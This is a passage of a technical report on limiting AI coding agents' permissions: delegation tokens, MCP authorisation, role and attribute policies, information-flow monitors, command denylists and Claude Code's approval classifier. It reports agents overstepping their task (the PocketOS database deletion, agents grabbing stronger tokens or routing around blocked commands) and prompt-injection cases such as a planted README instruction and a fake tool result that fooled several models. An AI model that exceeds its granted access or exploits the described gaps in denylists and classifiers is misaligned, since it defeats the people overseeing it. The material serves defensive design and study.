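Suppose the developer wants the agent to read from both staging and production but to delete only in staging. A single request with *S* = {read, delete} and *T* = {staging, production} covers all four combinations, including deleting in production. The harness should instead request a separate token for each environment. This would not work at the shop, though, because its staging and production resources share one cloud account and API address, so they have the same audience.

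Rich authorisation requests (RFC 9396) allow finer limits than scopes. NIST explains that they arose from concerns that scopes were static and coarse. The client sends a structured description of the access it wants, which can include the type of access, the actions and the particular resources. The provider has to define and enforce these descriptions, so a client cannot get finer control than the provider has built.

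Such requests can help when somebody must work out which servers are idle before anyone can issue a token for them. The shop could first give the agent a token that can only list servers and read their activity. The agent would then name four servers to delete, and if the developer approved, it would receive a second token that can delete those four. Checking a short list is easier for the developer than predicting what the agent might do with general access, but a careless check could still let a mistake through. If the clean-up also covered storage, for example, the developer might approve deleting `staging-images` because of its name.

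### A token that names both the developer and the agent

The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues (RFC 8693) lets a client trade one token for another. The harness sends a token that represents the developer and, optionally, one that represents the agent. The authorisation server then issues a new token for either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the developer, so the provider cannot distinguish the agent from the developer. Under delegation, which requires the agent's token, the new token identifies both.

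For the second stage of the clean-up, the contents of a delegation token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.cloud.example",
  "sub": "dev@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/agents/cleanup" },
  "client_id": "shop-coding-agent",
  "aud": "https://api.cloud.example",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "server_access",
    "actions": ["delete"],
    "servers": ["staging-test-1", "staging-test-2",
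                "staging-test-3", "staging-test-4"]
  }],
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119800
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, the authorisation server. It signs the token, so if the agent added a fifth server to the list, the signature would no longer match.
- `sub` is the subject, the developer whose rights the token draws on.
- `act` is the actor, the agent that is using those rights.
- `client_id` is the registered application that requested the token. Several agents may run under one registration.
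- `aud` is the audience. Only the cloud provider's API should accept the token.
- `authorization_details` comes from rich authorisation requests and lists the permitted action and the four servers. The token has no `scope` field, because a scope such as `servers:delete` could permit the deletion of every server in the account.
- `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 600 seconds apart, from 10:00 to 10:10 UTC on 1 December 2026.

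If the agent uses this token to try to delete `staging-images` or the order database, the provider refuses, whatever led the agent to try.

When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the authorisation server can name the sub-agent in `act` and nest the first agent inside it. This gives investigators a history of who delegated to whom. Jones and colleagues specify that a service must base its access decision on the main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The service should therefore not refuse a request just because a distrusted agent appears earlier in the chain.

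Services do not yet record agents uniformly. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity in `client_id`. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards provide the `act` field but no consistent way to use it across token types. That proposal reserves `client_id` for the application's registration and uses `act` for the party exercising the rights. Until providers agree on a convention, a team should make a test request to see which of these fields reaches the provider's log.

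### Approval while the agent runs

The two-stage clean-up needs the developer's approval after the agent has started. The harness can obtain this without a browser through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation protocol. The harness requests the additional access from the authorisation server, which contacts the developer separately, for instance through a phone notification. If the developer approves, the harness receives the new token.

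Kasselman and colleagues say that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not sufficient authorisation. The harness should convert the confirmation into a grant from the authorisation server. In the clean-up task, a prompt in the harness controls only the calls that pass through the harness. If the agent has no token that permits deletion, the provider refuses the deletion request whichever program on the laptop sends it.

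The same draft acknowledges that CIBA fits this use poorly, because it assumes that the client starts the process, whereas the need for confirmation may arise midway through a task. The provider may be the first to recognise that a particular deletion is sensitive. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes that the service answer a sensitive request with a challenge for that one operation. The client takes the challenge to the authorisation server, which obtains any approval needed. This is one person's proposal, not an agreed standard. Both methods depend on the developer reading each request, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows.

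### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used way to connect agents to outside tools. An MCP server offers the tools, and a client in the harness calls them. The 28 July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how the client and server should use OAuth. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes this revision as current in September.

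The client first sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to a document that identifies the authorisation server. The client then obtains the user's consent, receives an authorisation code and exchanges it for a token. Both the authorisation request and the token request must name the MCP server as the target, even if the authorisation server does not support resource indicators. The MCP server must check that each token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

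Under this last rule, an MCP server that manages the shop's cloud account cannot take the common shortcut of accepting the developer's cloud token from the agent and forwarding it to the provider. The server needs a separate token for the provider, which it could get by token exchange.

The rules leave more latitude on scopes. The client should request the scopes that the server names in its first refusal. If the server names none, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. The protocol intends that list to be the minimum for basic use, but this depends on whoever wrote the server. When a later operation needs more, the client should ask for a new token with the scopes it requested before plus the new ones. If *Sₖ* is the set of scopes after *k* such requests and *N* is the set for the next operation, then

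*Sₖ₊₁* = *Sₖ* ∪ *N*.

Permissions can be added to the set but never removed, so an agent that reads logs in the morning and deletes one server in the afternoon can end the day with a token that allows both. A team can avoid this by starting a new authorisation for each task.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only connections over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment instead. If the credentials are stored in environment variables, the agent's shell may be able to read them, as tests by Li and colleagues showed.

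### Agent identity standards in late 2026

The basic parts, including OAuth 2.0, token exchange and resource indicators, are published standards, but work on combining them for agents is at an early stage. By 9 September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption commits the group to working on the text but does not make it a standard.

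A draft charter for the IETF's OAuth group, which the IETF (2026) circulated in May, also adds new mechanisms for agents that act for users, including across organisations. It schedules two documents for submission to the IETF's steering group in December 2026. One is OAuth 2.1, which consolidates the core standard and its security advice. The other defines transaction tokens, which replace a general access token with one tied to a single transaction when a service calls its own internal components. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one participant, George Fletcher, mentioned more than 125 draft proposals, asked how the group should choose among them, and said there were too many for one person to read.

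OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) announced a white paper in October 2025 from the foundation's community group on identity management for AI. The group also answered a NIST request for information on agent security in March 2026. In a later presentation, summarised in OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*, the foundation's speaker said that existing frameworks can support agents working within a single organisation. The online shop's agent works this way, so the shop has little reason to wait for new standards, provided its cloud provider supports the existing ones.

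NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project in February to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of them. Its project page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, using "SI" (super intelligence) for AI. In mid-November, the page was still inviting comments to help decide the project's scope and whether a demonstration is the best format.

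### A 90-day token and a 10-minute token

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. If one leaks at a random point in its lifetime and nobody revokes it, a thief can use it for half that lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and five minutes for a 10-minute token. NIST warns that tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files, Markdown documents and logs. Someone who finds a 90-day token in last week's log can probably still use it, whereas a 10-minute token would have expired.

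A short token lifetime also limits the damage when revocation is slow. A provider can verify a signed token without contacting the authorisation server, so it may keep accepting a revoked token unless it checks the token's status with the server or receives a notice. With a 10-minute token, this can last at most 10 minutes.

However, an agent can easily do harm in ten minutes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. The harness also renews the token for as long as the task lasts, so an overeager or redirected agent always has a valid one. A short lifetime mainly protects against outsiders who copy the token. Even then, it helps little if the refresh token is in the same file, because a thief may be able to use it to get new access tokens.

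Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is a separate defence against token theft. It ties the token to a private key, which the client must use to sign a proof for each request, so a thief cannot use the token alone. This helps only if the thief cannot also copy the key.

An agent whose token expires in the middle of a task may use a more powerful one it finds nearby. OpenCode did this in Dhuri's tests when its own token did not work. Teams that shorten token lifetimes should therefore have the harness renew tokens automatically and should keep other credentials out of the agent's reach.

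### What a valid token cannot show

The staging token's fields record who is acting, for whom, where, on what and until when, but not why. The provider therefore receives the same request with the same token whether the developer's task or a planted instruction led to it. Kasselman and colleagues expect someone to translate the user's task into access requirements before the agent requests a token, but their draft does not cover how to do this.

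Audit records have the same gap. The draft requires a log entry to include the agent, the user it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related events, but not the user's request. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) likewise observe in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems do not consistently record what the user intended. A harness can partly fill this gap by storing the linking identifier with its transcript of the conversation. An investigator could then match a deletion to the messages that preceded it, but this would not prevent the deletion.

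Scope names can also be misleading. Jones and colleagues let each service define what its scopes mean, and MCP allows a broad scope to include narrower ones. A scope called `servers:write` might cover restarting a server, deleting it or opening it to the internet. The PocketOS token was created for domain names but could also delete a database. The shop should read the provider's documentation, then test the token in an account with nothing valuable in it by trying operations the provider should refuse.

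Even a precise token restricts only the requests that use it. On the developer's laptop, the shell can still read the original cloud token, the SSH keys and the database password. Exchanging the original token for a narrower one does not normally cancel it, as Jones and colleagues make clear. If *C* is the set of credentials the agent can read and *R*(*c*) is the set of operations that credential *c* permits, the operations open to the agent through its credentials are

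⋃ *R*(*c*), taken over all *c* in *C*.

Adding the 10-minute token to *C* doesn't change this union, because the original token already permits everything the new one does. The union shrinks only when somebody revokes the broad credentials or moves them where the agent's processes cannot read them. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model have no access to credentials. The model could print any token stored in a file that the agent's shell can open, so a harness must keep tokens outside the sandbox to meet this requirement.

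## Writing roles and policies for the agent

A separate identity lets the cloud provider and the harness recognise the agent, but someone still has to write the rules that apply to it. The shop can give the agent a role, which is a named set of permissions, or write rules that check facts about each request, such as which environment the requested server belongs to.

### Roles

In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns users to roles. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, define the model with sets of users, roles and permissions, where a permission approves an operation on one or more objects. Two relations connect the sets:

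*UA* ⊆ *Users* × *Roles*

*PA* ⊆ *Permissions* × *Roles*

*UA* records who has which role, and *PA* records which permissions belong to which role. At the start of a session, a user activates some of their roles. The permissions available in session *s* are

perms(*s*) = ⋃ {*p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA*}, taken over all roles *r* active in *s*.

Ferraiolo and colleagues limited users to people for simplicity, but noted that the concept could include autonomous agents. The shop could therefore register its agent as a user and create a role called `cleanup`, with permissions to list and delete servers and read their activity logs. If the shop removes a permission from the role, every agent with that role loses the permission.

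Such a role is too coarse for the clean-up task. Either it lets the agent delete every server in the account, including production servers, or the shop has to write a separate permission for each test server and update the role whenever a developer creates a new server.

### Rules that test attributes

Attribute-based access control avoids this upkeep. The system decides whether to allow a request by checking attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy (Hu, Ferraiolo et al., 2014). One rule can then cover every server labeled "staging", including servers that developers create later.

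Teams write such rules in policy languages, such as Amazon's Cedar, so that a program can evaluate them. The example below follows the format of the Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification for checking an agent's tool calls. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes its two main documents. A passport is a signed record of an agent's capabilities and limits, and a policy pack contains the rules for one capability. For the shop, simplified versions might look like this:

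```json
{
  "passport": {
    "agent_id": "cleanup",
    "status": "active",
    "capabilities": ["server.list", "server.delete"],
    "limits": { "environments": ["staging"], "min_days_idle": 30 }
  },
  "policy": {
    "capability": "server.delete",
    "rules": [
      { "condition": "environment NOT IN limits.environments",
        "deny_code": "wrong_environment" },
      { "condition": "days_idle < limits.min_days_idle",
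        "deny_code": "still_in_use" }
    ]
  }
}
```

When the agent tries to delete `staging-test-1`, the check runs as follows:

1. A hook in the harness holds the tool call before it runs.
2. The policy engine confirms that the passport is active and lists `server.delete`. If not, it refuses the call.
3. The engine looks up the policy for that capability. If there is none, it refuses the call.
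4. It tests each rule. If any condition is true, it refuses the call and returns the rule's code, which the harness can use to explain the refusal.
5. Otherwise it allows the call and signs a record of the decision.

A staging server that has been idle for 60 days passes, but a production server fails the environment rule. A request to delete `staging-images` fails at step 2 because the passport lists no capability for storage buckets. OAP evaluates its rules without a language model. The rules can only compare values and test whether an item is in a list, so the evaluation always finishes and gives the same answer for the same input.

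The harness should look up `environment` and `days_idle` in the provider's records rather than take them from the tool call. The model writes the tool call, so if it were wrong about a server, the check would use the same wrong values.

### The intersection rule

An agent that works for somebody else should satisfy three limits at once. Let *U* be the set of permissions the developer has, *A* the set in the agent's role, and *T* the set the task needs. If the agent could go outside *U*, the developer could use it to do things the shop has forbidden them to do. Going outside *A* would put the agent to work on jobs nobody meant it to have. Permissions outside *T* add nothing to the task and leave room for error. The agent should therefore hold only

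*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*.

Suppose the developer has 40 permissions, the agent's role covers 12 of them, and the task needs 3 of those 12.

| Limits enforced | Permissions the agent holds | Permissions the task does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's rights | 40 | 37 |
| Developer's rights and agent's role | 12 | 9 |
| Developer's rights, agent's role and task | 3 | 0 |

If the agent has a role but no task limit, it could still use nine unnecessary permissions by mistake. The count is only a rough guide to risk, since one permission to delete databases is more dangerous than eight to read logs. The agent can also do damage with the three necessary permissions if it applies them to the wrong server.

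RBAC does not produce this intersection by itself, because a session's permissions are the union of its active roles. An administrator who gives the agent the developer's role as well as `cleanup` therefore leaves it with all 40 permissions. To get the intersection, the system must check the three limits separately and require all of them to pass. It must also identify the user. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a competing system, points out that OAP authenticates the agent's passport but not the person behind each message. If several employees share the shop's agent through a chat channel, OAP alone cannot apply each employee's own limits.

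The task limit is the hardest to write. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, but acknowledges that this set is often unknown in advance.

### The confused deputy

Limiting the agent to the user's own rights addresses the confused deputy problem, which is named after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the company gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because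 the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. The intersection rule would have protected the billing file, because the user had no right to write to it. But applying the rule to every write would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, since users had no right to change that file either. The rule therefore suits work that a program does for its user. For its own records, such as an audit log that the developer must not edit, an agent needs separate authority that the user's request cannot direct.

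Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, in an older and stricter sense than OAP's. In this sense, a capability is a reference that both identifies an object and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

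*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that act by writing code. A compiler checks each piece of generated code before it runs, and the code can use only the tools and files that the surrounding program has given it references to. If any line uses anything else, none of the code runs, including the lines before it. On a benchmark of agents that use tools while dealing with users, LACUNA solved 76.0 percent of 392 tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a redirected model can still misuse every reference it has.

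An AI agent is easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler because it receives the developer's request and a stranger's README in the same list of messages. Suppose the README contains an instruction to delete `staging-test-9`, an idle server that the developer wants to keep. The developer has permission to delete that server, the agent's role allows deletion, and the task requires deleting servers, so the request passes all three limits unless the task limit specifies which servers the agent can delete.

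### Harmless permissions that are harmful together

An agent may need permission to read a database password to test a migration, and permission to post progress notes on a public issue tracker. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the agent to publish the password. A check that evaluates each call separately would allow both steps. Uchibeke acknowledges this limit in OAP, giving the example of several small transfers that together exceed the agent's allowed total.

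RBAC has a partial remedy called dynamic separation of duty. The administrator specifies a pair (*rs*, *n*), where *rs* is a set of roles, and no session may activate *n* or more of them. With *rs* = {secret reader, web poster} and *n* = 2, the agent could not activate both roles in one session. This would also block sessions in which combining the roles was harmless, and the agent could still save the password in a file during one session and post the file in another.

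Information-flow policies instead track where data has gone. SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built, labels each tool by what it acts on, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. While the agent works on a request, SEAgent maintains a graph whose arrows show which tools' results have reached the agent. In its policy language, the shop could write:

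```text
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:post_comment
Rule A.privacy=="PERSONAL" AND A.sensitivity=="HIGH"
```

If the agent has read the password with a tool that carries both labels, a later call to `post_comment` completes a matching path, and SEAgent blocks the call. SEAgent would also block a harmless comment, because the graph records which results the agent received but not what the agent wrote afterwards.

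On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14 percent to zero. Ji and colleagues measured its usefulness on other benchmarks. On one with 214 tasks, it wrongly blocked only two actions. Both came after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled as unfiltered content. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but then the policy would no longer protect against instructions planted in an article.

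Coding agents could face this choice often. One of SEAgent's policies blocks moderately or highly sensitive writes that follow unfiltered external content. If the shop labeled file edits that way, the agent could not fix code after reading a library's online documentation. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no policy, and its design rests on the assumption that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them, which the PocketOS deletion contradicts.

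CaMeL, another information-flow design, uses two language models. One plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, and the other processes untrusted text but cannot call tools, so planted text cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL also records where each value came from, so that a policy can refuse to send it to the wrong place. Ji and colleagues found that planted text could still change a value used in a step. In their example, a homeowner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message claiming that a different ID was the right one. The agent followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access. A stricter policy could refuse IDs from messages, but it would also block the homeowner's request.

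A shell weakens any policy that relies on tool labels, because this one tool can read a secret and upload it in a single command. Preventing that requires limits on the process itself.

### Grants that end with the subtask

An agent may no longer need a permission that it needed an hour ago. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay and notes that a token can remain valid after the agent has finished the task. In the clean-up, the agent's right to delete servers should end once it has deleted the four servers, even if the token is valid for several more minutes.

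Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws temporary permissions. Before the task starts, somebody writes a contract that lists the agent's initial permissions, the extra ones it may request, and the events that end them. In one example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another:

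1. The agent can edit `src/api.py` and run its tests.
2. It requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract provides for this request, so PORTICO issues a temporary handle for the file.
3. The agent edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle.
5. If the agent tries to use the old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

Only trusted events, such as a test run that the monitor launched, can end or renew a grant. The agent cannot do either by stating that it has finished a subtask or needs more time.

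Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never cancelled them. Both completed all ten runs of a test in which the agent later tried to reread a file. PORTICO refused every attempt, while the other version allowed them all. In six scripted cases with a forbidden write, PORTICO blocked the write each time, and the other version executed it. These results confirm that cancellation works as designed, but they do not show how often agents misuse leftover permissions.

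Agents finished fewer tasks under PORTICO than under a fixed list of allowed tools and paths. In 185 runs of coding tasks that often needed temporary access, they completed 87 percent under PORTICO and 97 percent under the fixed list. They completed 21 percent with only the initial permissions and no way to request more. Some failures under PORTICO happened because contracts granted too little access. On 14 tasks in real Python repositories, agents completed everything without a forbidden action under every arrangement tested, including full access, so those tasks showed no security benefit from restricting access.

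### Testing the Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke tested OAP in a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to transfer money. Under a permissive policy, 74.6 percent of attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. But the strictest policy gave the agent no ability to make payments at all, so any working check would have blocked every attempt. The contest showed that persuading the model did not defeat the policy engine, but not whether a policy can stop bad payments while letting good ones through.

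*APort Vault*, a follow-up by Uchibeke (2026), is a fairer test. It replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. At the three levels where the policy allowed payments to some recipients but not others, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 evaluations without the check. With it, they made none in 69,297 evaluations, 25,370 of which still included a successful payment.

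Many of the evaluations replayed attacks by the same person, so they are not independent. The attacks with the check came from 790 separate contest sessions. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the approximate upper limit on its true rate is 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 790 sessions, the limit is 3/790, or 0.38 percent of sessions.

One group of attackers caused 112 of the 140 forbidden transfers by typing a fake tool result showing that the recipient had already passed verification. This worked at least once on seven of the 14 models. It did not work on the policy engine, because the engine compared the actual recipient with the approved list and did not read the conversation.

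Uchibeke founded the company that develops OAP, but has released the data and the analysis script. The result covers only payments in a simulated bank with a single transfer tool. It also depends on the harness calling the hook every time, and on isolation to block other routes to the same service. A payment to an approved recipient can still be illegitimate, and Uchibeke did not judge whether the permitted payments had a genuine purpose. Every request in the test came from an attack, so the study cannot measure how often the check would block legitimate requests.

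### When the policy is wrong

All these systems enforce a policy that somebody wrote. In the 39 papers Rashidi reviewed, including those on PORTICO, SEAgent and OAP, every enforcement mechanism relies on an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in writing the policy. Rashidi adds that no access-control paper in the set addresses actions that look harmless but go beyond the user's request. This gap is more in what the papers studied than in what their systems can do. PORTICO refuses access to a file outside the contract whether the agent is overeager or under attack, but this helps only if the contract sets the right limits.

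Writing a correct policy is difficult. Hardy recalls that Tymshare's rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new exception made some previously secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate one. Similarly, when Santos-Grueiro tested faulty contracts, those that granted too little blocked necessary work, and PORTICO enforced grants even when they were wrong.

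The shop could make such an error by extending its policy to storage with a similar rule that lets the agent delete idle buckets labeled "staging". If `staging-images` still has its original label and the idle test counts only uploads, the rule could let the agent delete the bucket while customers are looking at its photographs. Before using the rule, the shop should test it on real resources for which people have already decided whether the agent should delete them. The test should include some that the agent ought to delete, since a policy that refuses everything would pass a test of only forbidden requests.

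Even without such errors, a policy decision is based only on the attributes the policy names. A staging server that has been idle for 45 days passes both rules in the shop's policy, even if the team has reserved it for a load test next week. The shop could add a `reserved_until` attribute, which would protect the server if somebody remembered to fill it in. Otherwise, the deletion will go ahead unless the harness first requires confirmation from someone who knows about the reservation.

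## Deciding which commands run without human approval

If the harness asked for approval before deleting the reserved server, a colleague who knows about the load test could prevent the deletion. But an agent may issue hundreds of commands in one session, and few people would think carefully about each. The harness therefore needs a way to decide which commands to run without asking. It can compare commands with fixed lists, leave the decision to a person, or use an approval classifier, a model that decides in a person's place. Claude Code can use all three in one session.

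### Command lists

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe the usual arrangement. The harness first compares a command with a denylist and refuses it if any rule matches. If the command matches an allowlist instead, the harness runs it. Everything else goes to a person or a classifier. With an imaginary command-line tool named `cloud`, the online shop's lists might look like this, where an asterisk stands for any text:

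```text
deny    cloud database delete *
allow   cloud server list *
allow   git status
ask     (everything else)
```

These rules match the text of a command, whereas the shop cares about its effect. Many different commands can have the same effect, so a denylist that names some of them leaves the others available. Chen and Lin state the condition for a complete denylist formally. Let *o* be an operation, such as reading a particular file. A denylist *L* fully blocks *o* only if

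for every command *c* and arguments *a*: (*c* with *a* performs *o*) ⇒ (some rule in *L* matches *c* with *a*).

A denylist fails to prevent an operation if it omits even one command that can perform it. To find out how often this happens, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public repositories that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They considered seven file operations, including reading, copying and deleting. If a list blocked at least one command that performs an operation, they assumed its author wanted to prevent that operation. A language model then proposed other commands that might do the same thing, and a program ran each one in a sandbox to check its effect.

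Among lists that tried to block a given operation, 69.0 to 98.6 percent missed at least one command that could perform it, depending on the operation. These figures are minimums because the model may also have missed some commands. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing, which suggests that the list writers did not know them. Commands with several uses were also more likely to be missing, perhaps because developers need them for harmless work. To fully block file reading on a standard Debian Linux installation, a list writer would have to add 217 commands on average.

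The percentages measure how many lists have a gap, not how often an agent exploits one. An agent that is about to delete a folder by mistake will probably use the most common command, which even a short list can block. But a blocked agent can try another way to complete the task, as Gemini CLI did in Li and colleagues' tests. The shop should therefore use the provider's permissions or a sandbox to prevent anything that must never happen, such as deleting the order database.

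Allowlists have the opposite problem, because the same command can have different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove old build files and recompile a program. A file in the project, called the Makefile, determines what `make clean` deletes. In one project it removes only the build folder, but in another it removes the source code and its history. An allowlist rule written for the first project would also let the command run in the second.

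Omitting a safe command from an allowlist only causes an extra prompt, but an entry that is too broad can let harmful commands run without one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of the rules covered a whole interpreter, such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so such a rule allows nearly anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores these rules, but it relies on a list to recognise them. Chen and Lin found that the list was incomplete and reported the gap to Anthropic.

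### Approval by a person

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but only 61 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks.

A perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were harmless, so the 97 percent approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The comparison with plans is also only suggestive, because a user can reject a safe plan for its poor design.

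Developers' own accounts give better evidence of inattention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". But respondents also said they pay more attention when the risk is higher, with about three quarters looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

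That adjustment works only if the prompt shows the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

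### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command by showing one to 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

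The testers refused the command in 13.6 percent of cases. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, giving both the human tester and the classifier a veto would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

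The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the usual explanation of approval fatigue, that people stop reading prompts because almost all the earlier ones were harmless. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

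The design's main weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no data to lose and little reason to know which files or servers mattered. The shop's developer would probably react more strongly to a command that deletes the shop's order database. The 13.6 percent may therefore be too low for developers at work, but the study cannot show by how much. The study also covers only clearly dangerous commands and does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked.

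A smaller study suggests that how well people supervise an agent depends heavily on the setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven. They had far fewer prompts than a coding session can produce, and each prompt described the action in plain language. The actions were also much milder than those in Anthropic's experiment, so some participants may have approved them because they did not mind.

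In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46.1 percent of them, so asking a person often failed to stop an action the model had flagged.

A third group wrote rules in advance and did worst, blocking about 40 percent. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed most decisions until the agent was running, when participants approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

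### How auto mode works

In the commercial agents that *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examines, users who tire of approval prompts often have only one alternative, a model that reviews actions automatically, and they may have little control over it. Anthropic's version is auto mode, which it made the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file cannot start a session with the checks bypassed, so a downloaded repository cannot disable them.

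Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the design in March:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that match the user's narrower allow rules.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.

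The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the second stage examines the same material, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

Both stages use a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs or searching for usable credentials. They also judge what the user authorised, and are instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

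When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the process instead.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong argument such as "the user already approved this" cannot influence the decision. It also removes tool results, because they may contain planted instructions. A separate filter scans these results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to redirect the agent.

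Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it was also given the explanations and results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

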